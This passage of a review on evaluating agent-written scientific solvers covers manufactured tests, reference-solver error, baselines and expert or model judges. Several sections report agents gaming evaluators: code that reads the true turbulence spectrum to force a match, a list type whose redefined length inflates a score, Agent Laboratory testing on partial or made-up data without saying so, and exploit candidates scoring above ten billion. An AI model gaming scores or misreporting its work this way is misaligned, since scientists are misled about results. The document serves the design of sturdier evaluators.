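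The models date from 2025, so their absolute scores are out of date. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of the 33 tasks at least once in five attempts, and 26 every time. GPT-5 wrote the best tests, with an average of 73.8% meeting both conditions. A more informative result comes from one task in which the models had to calculate the load at which a frame buckles. Given all the helper functions, nine of the ten models wrote a correct function, but none wrote a test that accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. So an agent that can write a good solver may still be unable to write its own evaluator.

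The table shows how five of the existing faulty programs for the rod do on four tests. The two accuracy tests, one with a manufactured source and one with no source, run to t = 0.1 and require an error below 0.2% at h = 0.025. The mirror test runs each program from an uneven profile and from its reverse. The zigzag test adds a small zigzag error at h = 0.01 and checks that the error doesn't grow.

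| Faulty program | Manufactured source | Mirror | Zigzag | No source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the profile by e^(−π²t) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Conductivity 1.1% too low | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Time step too long (r = 0.51) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Solves the left half and copies it | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Returns f/(π² − 1) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

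Every program fails at least one test, and removing any of the four tests would let one of the programs pass. When a search finds a new shortcut, the scientists can add it to the list so that later changes to the evaluator do not allow it again.

### How strict the pass mark should be

A good test problem is of little use if the pass mark is too loose. In *MOOSEnger*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that writes input files for MOOSE, a simulation framework from Idaho National Laboratory. With GPT 5.2, their system raised the share of requests that produced a working simulation from 5% to 89.5%. Because a simulation can run and still be wrong, they also tested the agent with the smaller Gemma 4 31B model on ten manufactured problems covering heat, fluid flow, elasticity and other physics.

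A language model judged that all ten input files represented the requested problem, but only eight ran and met the accuracy limit. Running the files immediately exposed two mistakes that the judge had missed. In one file, the agent had wrongly set up the condition that fixes the average of the solution. In the other, it had put function names where MOOSE expected numbers.

The accuracy limit was an absolute root-mean-square error of 0.1 over a unit square. One of the manufactured solutions, sin(πx) sin(πy), has a root-mean-square value of 0.5, so an answer that was 20% too small everywhere would have passed. The agent's errors were between 0.0001 and 0.023, so the loose limit made no difference to this result. Li and colleagues used one mesh per problem and plan to add refinement studies.

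### Manufacturing realistic problems from data

Handwritten solutions tend to be smooth and simple, and a solver that handles them well may do badly on realistic flows. GAV, Li and Mou's environment for agents, learns what realistic solutions look like and manufactures problems from them.

Its main experiment uses the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid in a square box with two fixed obstacles. Li and Mou first solved 100,000 problems numerically and used 80,000 of the solutions to train a generative model. They fitted each flow with a smooth formula, made of cosines in space and polynomials in time, whose form keeps the fluid incompressible and still at the walls. They trained the model to produce new sets of coefficients for this formula. Each set defines a complete flow, and substituting that flow into the equations gives the matching force on the fluid, so the flow is an exact solution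 for that force and no solver has to run.

The agent can request new problems and read the starting velocity and the force at any point. It can also request two other kinds of problem. *Guided* problems come from a model that predicts where the current program will do badly. In a separate run, the program's average error rose after all four updates of that model, so the guidance found harder problems. *Perturbed* problems add finer detail than the generator normally produces.

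Two GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked in parallel for five rounds of up to four hours. Their final solver had an average error of 0.1046% on 32 test problems. Three established packages solved the same problems:

| Solver | Average error |
|---|---|
| Agents' solver | 0.1046% |
| FEniCSx | 0.3510% |
| COMSOL | 1.6352% |
| Nektar++ | 1.9042% |

This comparison does not show that the agents' method is better than the packages' methods. Li and Mou do not report the mesh sizes or running times of the three packages, and any of them might have done better on a finer mesh. The agents' solver used two grids of about a million cells each, and the agents had spent five rounds adapting it to this one box.

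### Which parts of GAV helped

Li and Mou repeated a shorter version of the experiment with one part of GAV removed at a time. The complete version, without guided or perturbed problems, reached an error of 0.441%. Replacing the learned solutions with random smooth ones raised the error to 1.468%, and replacing the exact answers with numerical ones from Nektar++ raised it to 0.988%. Restricting the agents to inputs on a 64 × 64 grid during development raised it the most, to 5.211%.

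Each figure comes from a single three-round run, so the smaller differences could be partly luck. GAV cut the errors of three existing agent systems, including CodePDE and AutoNumerics, by more than a factor of ten. Those systems originally had 64 fixed problems, with inputs available only on a grid. GAV gave them new problems and free access to the inputs at the same time. Judging by the largest difference, the free access may account for much of the gain.

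Adding the guided and perturbed practice problems had mixed effects on error, measured on 96 further problems made without the generator. Error rose from 0.19% to 1.06% for CodePDE and from 0.31% to 0.96% for AutoNumerics, but fell from 0.27% to 0.07% for PDE-SHARP. With one run per system, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that harder practice problems reliably produce a better solver.

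### Sound numerics or a fit to the tests?

The agents' notes describe two tricks in the final Navier–Stokes solver. One came from round 2, when an agent found that finer grids did not consistently reduce the error, because the shape of the obstacles on the grid changed with the spacing. The agent therefore solved each problem on a 1008 × 1008 grid and a 1056 × 1056 grid and averaged the results.

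Ordinary convergence theory does not justify this average. If the error were C·h², it would be about 10% larger on the coarser grid, and the average would be less accurate than the finer grid alone. The average can help only if some errors differ irregularly between the two grids and partly cancel, as errors from jagged obstacle edges might. The gain is real for this box, but the obstacles never move, so the agents could pick a pair of grids that happens to suit the obstacles' positions. Shifting the obstacles by a fraction of a cell, or doubling both grids, would show whether the gain persists.

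In round 3, an agent noticed that a polynomial of degree 24 described how the force changed over time. The agent replaced 61 snapshots of the force with a polynomial through 25 snapshots, which saved computing time with almost no loss of accuracy.

Polynomial interpolation is a standard method for smooth functions, but it can be exact on these test problems because the generator builds each flow from polynomials in time. The equations multiply the velocity by its own derivatives, so if the velocity has degree d in time, the force has degree at most 2d. Interpolating the force through 25 snapshots gives a polynomial of degree up to 24, which is exact whenever d is 12 or less. The guided and perturbed problems are also polynomials in time, so none of them tests interpolation on a force that isn't a polynomial. A real force might include a brief pulse. The runs last 0.12 time units, and the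 snapshots are about 0.008 apart near the middle, so the solver could miss a pulse lasting 0.002 completely.

The polynomial is a sound numerical method, but it relies on an unsafe assumption. A safer solver would compare the polynomial with a few extra snapshots and take more if they disagreed. An evaluator could encourage this check by including some problems in which the force changes suddenly.

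### Held-out tests that differ in kind

GAV used separate sets of problems for development, for choosing a program after each round, and for the final held-out test. The selection problems were new each round, which helped in round 5, when an agent adjusted how the solver weighted its two grids. The change reduced the error on a few development problems but brought no improvement on the new selection problems, so the system kept the old version.

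Mohammadzadeh and colleagues plan to keep some future FEM-Bench tasks private, so that models cannot learn the answers from published copies. Secrecy isn't enough if the new problems come from the same generator as the old ones, because they can show that a program is overfitted to particular problems but not that it relies on a pattern common to all the generator's problems.

Li and Mou therefore made the 96 further problems by blending pairs of numerical solutions that the agents had never used. The final solver's error on these problems was 0.1256%, close to the original 0.1046%. This is good evidence that the solver does not depend on the generative model. But the blended flows have the same obstacles and the same polynomial form in time, so they cannot test either trick.

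The results were less consistent for plasmas (gases of charged particles), where agents wrote programs to predict quantities such as density and heat flow. In five of six runs, the improvement between the first and last rounds carried over to independently constructed problems. In the sixth run, by GPT-6 Astra, the average error fell by 73% on generated problems but rose 5.69-fold on six problems based on unused spacecraft measurements. Most of that rise came in round 3, when the error on generated problems also reached roughly its final level.

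The error rose from 0.0000015 to 0.0000087, an increase few users would notice, and was still about 300 times smaller than on the generated problems. Selecting on generated problems can therefore make a program worse on others.

A test suite needs both perturbed and independent problems, because independent problems can also miss faults. In a run on a different plasma problem, the program chosen in round 5 failed badly on three perturbed problems, which contributed 99.9% of its total test error, but its error on the eight independent problems had hardly changed.

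### What GAV's reliability bound assumes

The bound that Li and Mou prove compares the average error on M test problems with the true average on real ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relative difference is at most

(a + b)/(1 − a)

where a = ν√(2ε) + κε and b = ν√(2 ln(2/δ)/M) + κ ln(2/δ)/M. Here ε limits how far the generator's problems are from the real ones, measured by KL divergence, while ν and κ describe how much the program's error varies between problems. The bound requires a to be less than 1.

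If ε = 0.01, ν = 1 and κ = 0, then at 95% confidence the measured average could be off by up to 72% with 32 test problems and up to 26% with 1,000. Even with infinitely many problems the limit is 16%, because more tests cannot correct for a generator that produces slightly the wrong problems.

The bound is much weaker for a program that fails rarely but badly. If 3 problems in 64 cause nearly all the error, ν is at least about 4.5. With 64 test problems and the same ε, the bound is then nearly 600%.

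The proof also assumes that the test problems are independent draws from the generator. In the main experiment, 21 of the 32 problems were guided or perturbed, so the bound does not apply directly to the 0.1046% figure.

Li and Mou met the condition that nobody uses the test problems to choose the program. They chose programs on separate problems and decided in advance to report the last round. Using the test score to pick the best of the five rounds would have violated the condition, as would changing the search after a poor test result and retesting on the same problems. Since GAV can generate new problems without running a solver, the simplest safeguard is to draw a new test set for each final evaluation.

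## Reference solvers, and right answers from wrong physics

Manufactured problems have exact answers, but many of the flows, structures and reactors that scientists simulate differ greatly from them. For those, an evaluator usually compares each candidate with a *reference solver*, a trusted program run at high resolution. The reference solver has its own errors, which limit what the comparison can establish.

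### How reference error changes a ranking

Suppose the reference differs from the exact answer by at most δ, and a candidate differs from the reference by D. By the triangle inequality, the candidate's true error lies between D − δ and D + δ. The reference's error can make one candidate look better than it is and another look worse, so their order is certain only if their measured differences are more than 2δ apart.

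Suppose the evaluator for the rod lacks the exact solution and uses the explicit solver with h = 0.05 as its reference. The table gives the height of the hump at t = 0.1 for four candidates.

| Candidate | Hump height | Difference from reference | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 0.37165 | 0% | 0.29% |
| Same method, h = 0.025 | 0.37244 | 0.21% | 0.07% |
| Exact formula | 0.37271 | 0.29% | 0% |
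| Same method, h = 0.1 | 0.36841 | 0.87% | 1.15% |

The comparison correctly puts the coarse solver last, but it ranks the other three in reverse order of accuracy. A search that used it would keep the copy and drop the exact formula. It would also reward an agent for imitating the reference's errors, since a program that computed the exact answer and then lowered it by 0.29% would get a perfect score. The coarse solver also looks more accurate than it is, because it shares the reference's method and errs in the same direction.

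This matters little at the start of a search, when candidates may be wrong by 20%, but it matters a great deal near the end. The evaluator should therefore stop rewarding reductions in D once D falls below δ.

The simplest remedy is to refine the reference solver's grid. With h = 0.0125, the reference error would be 0.02%. The finer grid takes 64 times as much computation, but the evaluator needs only one reference run per test problem, however many candidates it scores.

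Scientists can also bound the error. Richardson extrapolation estimates δ without guaranteeing it. The explicit heat solver allows a guarantee, because none of its weights is negative and errors therefore never grow. The total is at most the sum of what the steps add:

error ≤ t (Δt/2 + h²/12) M

where M is the largest fourth derivative of the starting profile, here π⁴, or about 97. With h = 0.05 and Δt = 0.001, the bound is 0.0069. The actual error is 0.0011, so the guarantee is sound but more than six times too pessimistic. Few nonlinear solvers have a bound this simple.

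A third remedy is to compare the result with that of a second, independent code. If the two results differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two codes with the same 1.1% mistake in the conductivity would still agree. Different teams using different methods are less likely to make the same coding mistake, but they may have started from the same wrong equation.

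### Speed comparisons at unequal accuracy

Evaluators often also use the reference as the baseline for speed, but its high accuracy makes it slow. Suppose the reference is the explicit heat solver with h = 0.025, and a candidate with an error of 1.2% runs ten times faster. The evaluator reports a tenfold speedup. But with h = 0.1, the same solver has an error of 1.15% and runs 64 times faster than the reference, so the candidate is about six times slower than that solver at nearly the same accuracy.

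*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found this mistake throughout the research on machine-learning solvers for fluid equations. The paper sets two rules for a fair comparison. The solvers must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the baseline must be an efficient numerical method. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 broke at least one rule. The articles that followed both tended to report smaller gains.

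The two researchers then re-ran ten of the articles' comparisons against stronger baselines, and the standard method won in seven. For the most-cited article, the gain shrank from up to 1,000 times to 7 times. They rated the articles by their own judgement, but they passed an article whenever they were unsure, so the count of 60 is unlikely to be much too high.

*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) examines the same question in the design of stiff structures. One of its tests examines a single claim through four comparisons between Optimize Any Topology, a generative model that proposes where to place material, and a classical optimiser.

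| Comparison | Speed gain |
|---|---|
| Times published in the original article | 134 |
| Both original programs on one machine | 78.6 |
| Efficient version of the same classical algorithm | 18.6 |
| Classical run timed only until its design is as good | 1.7 or 3.5 |

The last row has two values because Yang and Wang defined "as good" in two ways. They first required only equal stiffness. In one problem, the classical design reached equal stiffness by using more material, so after the runs they added a limit on material. This raised the generative model's advantage from 1.7 to 3.5. A test of equal quality has to cover everything that a method can trade for the measured quantity. Yang and Wang also waited until after the runs to find the point where the classical code matched the generative model, which favours the classical code because a real user would not know when to stop it.

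Weak baselines explained only some of the reported gains. A second method, HGTO, took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the classical code at equal quality. Of six others, two kept their advantage, one lost most of it, one turned out to be slower, and two could not be compared fairly. One of the two that kept their advantage was still about 16,000 times faster than the classical code in its own article. But that code needed more than 4,600 structural analyses per design, and Yang and Wang did not try a better classical algorithm.

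A learned solver also costs something to build. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) recommends separating the cost of developing a solver from the cost of each further solution. If training takes N classical solutions at cost c each plus other costs T, and each later use costs q, the learned solver saves money only after

n > (Nc + T)/(c − q)

uses, which is always more than N. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, recalculated one published gain of 440 times per use and got about 1.5 times once data and training counted.

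In their own test, on flow through a porous material, a network trained on 1,000 solutions broke even after about 30,000 uses on a 64 × 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The finer grid made the network slower but no more accurate, so a classical solver on a coarse grid could still match its accuracy. The same calculation applies to a solver written by agents, with the language model's fees and thousands of evaluations in place of training, so a physicist who will run the solver fifty times may never recover the cost of the search.

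### Simulation files that run but solve the wrong problem

A reference comparison is only useful if the candidate is set up to solve the same problem as the reference. Song, Liu and colleagues checked this without looking at the simulation output in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (May 2026, later extended with newer models). They asked language models to write input files for the simulation framework MOOSE from 220 written descriptions, and had an expert's file for each one.

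A MOOSE file lists the terms of the equation as separate objects, so a program can read the equation from the file. The verifier looks up each object in a table and records which term it adds, to which variable, with what coefficient, and in which region. It does the same for the boundary and initial conditions, and records whether the problem is steady or changes with time. It then puts the list into a standard form, for example by adding up repeated linear terms, pairs each item with one from the expert's file, and marks every check as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to one part in a million, and an object missing from the table leaves the file unresolved.

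In a MOOSE file for the rod, this verifier would accept a diffusion term split into two parts with coefficients 0.4 and 0.6. It would flag the calibrated solver's coefficient of 0.989, no matter how small its error is on one grid.

Song and colleagues tested the verifier on altered versions of the expert files. It accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged. A plain comparison of objects would have flagged 742 of them. Of 1,313 changes to the physics, the verifier flagged 1,286 and accepted none. The other 27 were unresolved or left no equation to read.

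Among the generated files that ran, 41% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% from GPT-5.4 and 60% from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained at least one confirmed violation, most often a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. In a second test, where each model first wrote down the intended physics, the rate was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The OpenAI models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might do much better in normal use. In the subset of files that the researchers solved, 56 of the 63 with violations gave answers that differed from the expert's by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 that passed every check.

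Two of those six differed from the expert's answer by about 100%, and in both cases errors in the reference caused part of the difference. The files had the right equations and finer meshes than the expert's, 2 mm against 5 mm and 1 mm against 2.5 mm. But the solution changed over a distance of about 0.3 mm, so none of these meshes could resolve it. An evaluator that scored closeness to the reference would have failed two correct formulations.

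In the opposite case, one generated file set a diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores, but its answer still matched because the solution was uniform and nothing diffused. A check that only compared outputs would have passed this file, even though it would give wrong answers on any problem where the solution varies.

The verifier does not check the mesh, the coordinate system, the solver's convergence or the discretisation error. It also raises false alarms when a file uses other units, a mirrored geometry or an equivalent equation that it doesn't recognise. It treats the expert's file as correct, although a revision of the benchmark fixed 38 terms in 34 of the 220 files. It also needs a language that lists terms one by one, but in a typical hand-written solver the terms are spread through loops and array operations.

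Agents usually have no expert specification to check against. When Song and colleagues replaced it with the model's own reading of the request, the verifier's reports made some models' files worse. GPT-5.4 mini scored lower in 35 cases. In 28 of them, its reading of the request was wrong, so it introduced new errors by removing a reported violation. With the expert's specification, the reports helped all four models tested more than asking them to check their own work did. A program can therefore check the equations only against an independent statement of them.

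### Valid answers that an evaluator rejects

An evaluator can also fail correct work if it uses one of several valid conventions and the task doesn't specify which. Wu's *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* describes a benchmark task on photosynthesis in leaves. An agent reviewing the task replaced some of the reference's choices with others that plant physiologists could defend, such as a different enzyme constant or electron transport formula. Several of these alternatives failed badly. The reference followed one established family of models, which the task description did not name.

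Wu's remedy was to name the family and clarify whether the light figure meant the light the model uses directly, while still withholding the constants and equations. The task would stay hard, but an expert who reasoned correctly could pass it. The blog post covers only one task and reports no results from after the change, but the distinction is sound. Withholding constants makes sense in an exam, but a scientist who wants a working model has no reason to do it.

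An unstated convention can also mislead a search. The agent receives a score for every candidate, so it can find the constants that score best by trial and error. These values may then look like a discovery about leaves when they only reproduce a choice made by whoever wrote the reference.

Designers can look for such conventions by running the evaluator on correct programs that differ in style, much as Song and colleagues did with their rewrites. For the rod, one program might count heat flow to the right as positive, while another counts flow to the left as positive. If the evaluator compares raw numbers, one of them gets a relative error of 200%.

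### A search for turbulence models

Agents can also search for the equations themselves. *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a problem where the researchers knew the true law. Turbulence simulations need formulas for effects that the grid is too coarse to show or that the equations leave out. In the paper's system, the language model GPT-5-mini proposes a formula and writes it into a flow solver. The solver calculates how the score changes with each coefficient and uses these gradients to tune the formula. Each run had 30 experiments.

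The first case was a two-dimensional flow that a steady force keeps stirring. In the true flow, motion with wavenumber k (large k means small eddies) loses speed at the rate

D(k) = α + ν_h k⁴

in addition to ordinary viscosity. The drag α, 0.15, acts on all scales, and the *hyperviscosity* ν_h, 5·10^(−7), acts almost entirely on the smallest. The agent received the flow's energy spectrum, which gives the energy at each wavenumber, but not this law. The score to minimise was

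J = 100 Σ w(k) (log₁₀ E(k) − log₁₀ E_ref(k))²

where E is the candidate's spectrum, E_ref is the true one, and the weights w(k) are proportional to 1/k and add up to 1. A score of 1 corresponds to a typical error of about 26% in the energy.

| Model | J | Hyperviscosity (true value 5·10^(−7)) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, with half the true drag | 41.4 | none |
| Starting model plus hyperviscosity | 4.06 | 5.2·10^(−7) |
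| Neural network | 1.67 | no such coefficient |
| Tuned drag plus hyperviscosity | 0.76 | 4.5·10^(−7) |
| The same plus an eddy viscosity | 0.34 | farther from the true value |

In the run restricted to explicit formulas, the agent found the correct form of the law, with a drag of 0.138 and a hyperviscosity 10% too low. In its last experiment, it added a Smagorinsky term, which the true law does not contain. This term is a standard *eddy viscosity* that damps the flow more where it is strongly sheared. The score more than halved, and the hyperviscosity moved away from its true value. The best estimate of the hyperviscosity, 4% too high, came from the model with J = 4.06, which scored worse because its drag was still wrong.

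The spectrum constrains the total damping much more tightly than the individual terms. At k = 50, the true law damps at a rate of 3.275. A drag of 0.138 and a hyperviscosity of 4.5·10^(−7) give only 2.95, but an extra constant viscosity of 0.00013 would make up the difference. An eddy viscosity can therefore replace part of the hyperviscosity.

The drop from 0.76 to 0.34 may also be partly due to chance, because the flow is chaotic and the score varies between runs. Liu and colleagues put that variation at about 0.5 in their second case, which used nearly the same score. Either way, a search that keeps the lowest-scoring model would keep the one with the false term.

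The neural network had 26,000 parameters and took the flow's current spectrum as its input, so it could have adjusted the damping as the flow changed. But its output varied by less than one part in ten million, so it had in effect learned a fixed damping curve. The curve had roughly the right shape, except for a dip at the wavenumber where the force acts that is absent from the true law.

Liu and colleagues also checked statistics that the score did not include, such as the rate at which *enstrophy*, a measure of how strongly the fluid spins, passes from large eddies to small ones. In the true flow, this transfer stops well before the grid scale. It stopped at the same wavenumber in the three models they examined (hyperviscosity only, tuned drag plus hyperviscosity, and the network), but not in the starting model. This is good evidence that the three models are more than curve fits, but it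 doesn't show which one had the right law.

In a separate test, the researchers supplied the correct form and left only the two coefficients unknown. Tuning with gradients recovered both. When the agent could use only the scores, it kept adjusting the drag, because changing the hyperviscosity hardly affected the score near the starting point.

In another run on the same problem, whose log is published, the agent tried to use the reference more directly. In experiment 17, it proposed code that would read the true spectrum from its file during the simulation and apply a force to push the flow towards it. The system's validator eventually accepted the program, which then crashed because of an unrelated coding error. If the program had worked, it might have lowered the score, but it would have been useless for any flow whose true spectrum is unknown.

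### The other two cases

In the second case, the agent had to choose an eddy viscosity that made a 64 × 64 simulation reproduce the spectrum of a 512 × 512 one. There was no known law to recover. Two quite different formulas did about equally well. The Smagorinsky model scored 0.66, and a modified version of Leith's, another classical model, scored 0.71, a difference well within the noise. A neural network scored 1.96.

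Neither formula was better on every check outside the score. The modified Leith model came closest to the true distribution of vorticity gradients, which measure how sharply the spin changes from place to place. The Smagorinsky model worked better on coarser and finer grids because its formula includes the grid spacing, while the modified Leith model contains a fixed cutoff and a fixed offset. All three models still worked with half and double the stirring force. The better choice depends on whether the user cares more about small-scale structure or about changing the grid.

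The third case was flow through a three-dimensional channel, on a grid too coarse to resolve the layer next to the walls. A *wall model* has to supply the friction there, usually from the fluid's speed a short distance from the wall. The score measured the error in the average velocity profile. A standard model scored 55.9, and the agent's two best models scored 17.9 and 16.5.

Both of the agent's models apply nearly constant friction, regardless of the nearby fluid's speed. The standard model would give the correct friction at the correct speed, but it predicts too much because the coarse simulation supplies a speed that is too high. The agent's models lower the score largely because their output depends less on that faulty speed. This is a reasonable way to improve this particular simulation, but it provides no rule for how friction changes with the flow rate, and Liu and colleagues trained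 the models at only one flow rate. The standard model also remained closer to the reference in the *logarithmic region*, a layer farther from the wall. The size of the velocity fluctuations, which the score did not include, was similar for all the models.

### Predicting a statistic or identifying a mechanism

A matching statistic may not identify the law behind it. Suppose heat spreads along the rod with diffusivity κ and also leaks through its sides at a rate β. A temperature profile that starts as sin(πx) then decays at the rate κπ² + β. This rate is 9.87 both for a rod with κ = 1 and no leak and for one with κ = 0.9 and β = 0.987, so neither more precise measurements of this profile nor a longer search can distinguish the two. Starting from sin(2πx) does distinguish them, because the rates become 39.5 and 36.5. At t = 0.1, the leaky rod's profile is 34% higher than the other's.

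Even a very small test error does not show that a network has learned the right physics. Huang and colleagues re-ran a network designed to learn a *Green's function*, the response of a system to a source at a single point. They used a problem on which, in principle, only the correct function gives correct predictions. The network's test error was about 10^(−7), but the function it had learned lacked the true function's symmetry and violated the boundary condition.

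Prediction is the right target when the user needs the statistic itself and will use the model under conditions that match the tests. For example, an engineer who wants the average velocity in one channel, on one grid, can use a wall model that compensates for the grid's errors. The evaluator should then cover the whole range of intended use, and it need not penalise a formula for being physically odd.

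The search should aim to identify the mechanism when scientists want to explain the flow, predict the effect of an untested change, or reuse a coefficient in another equation. The evaluator then needs experiments for which rival laws predict different results, such as a second starting profile for the rod, or a different stirring force or drag for the turbulent flow. It should also accept an added term only if the term improves the score by more than the noise, and still does so under the new conditions.

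Scientists can test such an evaluator on known laws before relying on it for an unknown one. They can generate data from several laws, hide the laws from the agent, and count how often the top-scoring candidate has the right terms. In one such trial, Liu and colleagues' first case, the search found the right terms and then replaced them with a model that scored better.

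## What expert review adds and where it fails

In *domain review*, experts in the field inspect the candidates, their code and their results. They specify the target before the search, investigate suspicious gains during it, and decide afterwards what a result shows. A turbulence specialist, for example, might have questioned the false term that the search added to the known law, even though the term improved the score.

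### Specifying the target

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the particular problem. They don't quantify the difference, but their experiment on *Nikodym sets* shows how much a single fact can help. In a plane of q² points, a set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, and it eventually found several. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about 1,030,000.

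The hint gave a better idea of what to aim for, but no method. It came from published work, so someone had to know the literature to provide it. On an open problem, an expert can only guess what figure to aim for.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detail matters in a different task, where an agent at Meta wrote benchmarks to test other agents. A good benchmark had to pass five automatic quality checks and still be hard to solve. One benchmark involved judging whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolved the criticisms. When a person gave the agent a one-sentence aim, the main test model scored 84.4 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark. When the agent was given a detailed specification and a selection of source material, the same model scored 43.5. The source material may account for part of that difference. The effect also varied by topic. The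 score of Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the design, dropped from 83.1 to 65.9 on this benchmark but only from 90.7 to 84.4 on another.

Experts seldom know the full specification at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the May 2026 study of AlphaEvolve users, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months and interviewed them. The mathematicians typically ran short experiments, saw what went wrong, and changed the problem before committing to a run of several days.

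One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few flat cuts as possible. The search stalled because the score changed only when the search saved a whole cut. The mathematician suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but would still favour complete ones. Without the warning, a programmer could easily have chosen a score that led the search towards slicing most of the edges instead of all of them.

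### Screening the evaluator before a run

AlphaEvolve's interface also includes a *critique agent*, a language model that inspects the evaluator before the search starts. Its prompt lists shortcut patterns the developers have seen before. The mathematicians found it helpful. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes it as effective against common shortcuts, but the paper gives no detection rate and acknowledges that the evidence for such tools is limited.

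Shortcuts still emerged often. One user's program created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Python allows such a type to return any number as its length. If the score were the number of points in a set, a list of 10 points could pass as a list of 1,000. The evaluator can prevent this by copying the points into an ordinary list and counting them itself. Developers can add a known trick to the critique agent's prompt, but the agent is less likely to recognise one that nobody has described.

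### Clues that the score omits

An AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so the mathematicians rarely diagnosed a run by reading code. Instead, they looked at the objects the programs had built, pictures of those objects, and how the score changed over time. A series of gains no larger than rounding error suggested that the search had stopped making real progress.

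A physicist reviewing heat solvers can also check how running time changes with the grid. Halving the grid spacing h makes the explicit solver about eight times slower, but the program that multiplies the starting profile by e^(−π²t) takes only twice as long. Some excellent methods also scale that well, so this result justifies reading the code but not rejecting the program.

A reviewer can find a fault before anyone runs the program by checking limiting cases. The agent's wall models for channel flow applied nearly constant friction, whatever the speed of the nearby fluid. An engineer would check the case where the fluid is at rest, because the friction should then be zero.

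A result can also be too good for its method. If the explicit solver's error at h = 0.1 fell from the usual 1.2% to 0.04%, a physicist would ask for a refinement study before believing it.

This kind of suspicion is most useful when the best possible score is known. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) set such a limit for systems that carry out research and write papers. The systems had to classify sequences of symbols by a hidden rule. In some runs, the researchers secretly reversed 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect classifier would score 70%. A system called Agent Laboratory reported 71% in one run. Its code showed that it had tested its method on only part of the data, which its paper did not mention. In another run, it made up its own data set and reported 66%, which was below the limit, so a reviewer could not have detected the problem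 from the score alone.

### How well automatic judges agree with experts

Because experts have little time, several groups have used language models as reviewers. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AUTOMAT, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 85 claims from published papers. An automatic judge inspects the files and scores each attempt from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as success. A materials scientist also scored 40 of the attempts without seeing the judge's assessment.

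The two sets of scores had a *weighted kappa* of 0.69. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here means the average squared difference between the judge's and the experts' scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. This average is 0.825 in the published counts and would be 2.65 if the scores were paired at random, so κ = 1 − 0.825/2.65 = 0.69. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

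The same counts show that the judge separated success from failure better than kappa suggests. The experts passed all 13 attempts that the judge passed, and only two that it failed. Much of the remaining disagreement came from five attempts that the experts scored 3 and the judge scored 1. However, the experts failed only 25 attempts, so the judge's true rate of wrongly passing failures could be as high as about 12%.

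Two features of the test limit what it shows about replacing experts. First, the judge had a step-by-step procedure written by experts. That procedure wouldn't exist in a search for a new method, and deciding whether an unfamiliar procedure is sound is harder than deciding whether an agent has followed a known one. Second, agreement was 0.83 on tasks where the agent only had to interpret existing output, but 0.59 on tasks where it had to rebuild the work from the paper's text.

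In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested programs that language models wrote using PETSc, a large library of numerical solvers. The programs often gave the right answer but handled errors with a command that PETSc had replaced in 2022. Such programs pass ordinary tests, but a PETSc developer would notice the old command at once. One of the framework's 14 evaluators is therefore a fixed rule that checks error handling. Of the 29 programs that compiled and ran, 20 scored exactly 0.30 out of 1 on that rule. Once an expert has put such knowledge into a rule, a computer can apply it to every candidate.

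The framework uses a language model to judge less clear-cut qualities, such as readability and choice of solver. When the researchers replaced this judge with another model and rescored the same 12 working programs, the total scores changed by an average of 1.1 points out of 100, and by 4.5 at most. But the language model determines only about a third of the total, so on a 100-point scale, the parts it judges changed by an average of around 3 points, and by around 13 at most. Two models can also agree because they miss the same faults, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared either model's scores with those of PETSc experts.

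### Looking for shortcuts automatically

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes *Vesper*, a search system in which a second agent inspects every candidate and rejects those that exploit the evaluator. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The second agent rejected 7.8% of candidates from the stronger of two models in one configuration and 16.6% in another, but none from the weaker model. NIST describes a similar pattern in tests with impossible tasks, where more capable models generally cheated more, although some of the newest models cheat much less than their predecessors.

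Without the second agent, the stronger model's runs produced scores above ten billion. A short calculation is enough to reject those. The circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, so the sum of the radii can't exceed

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

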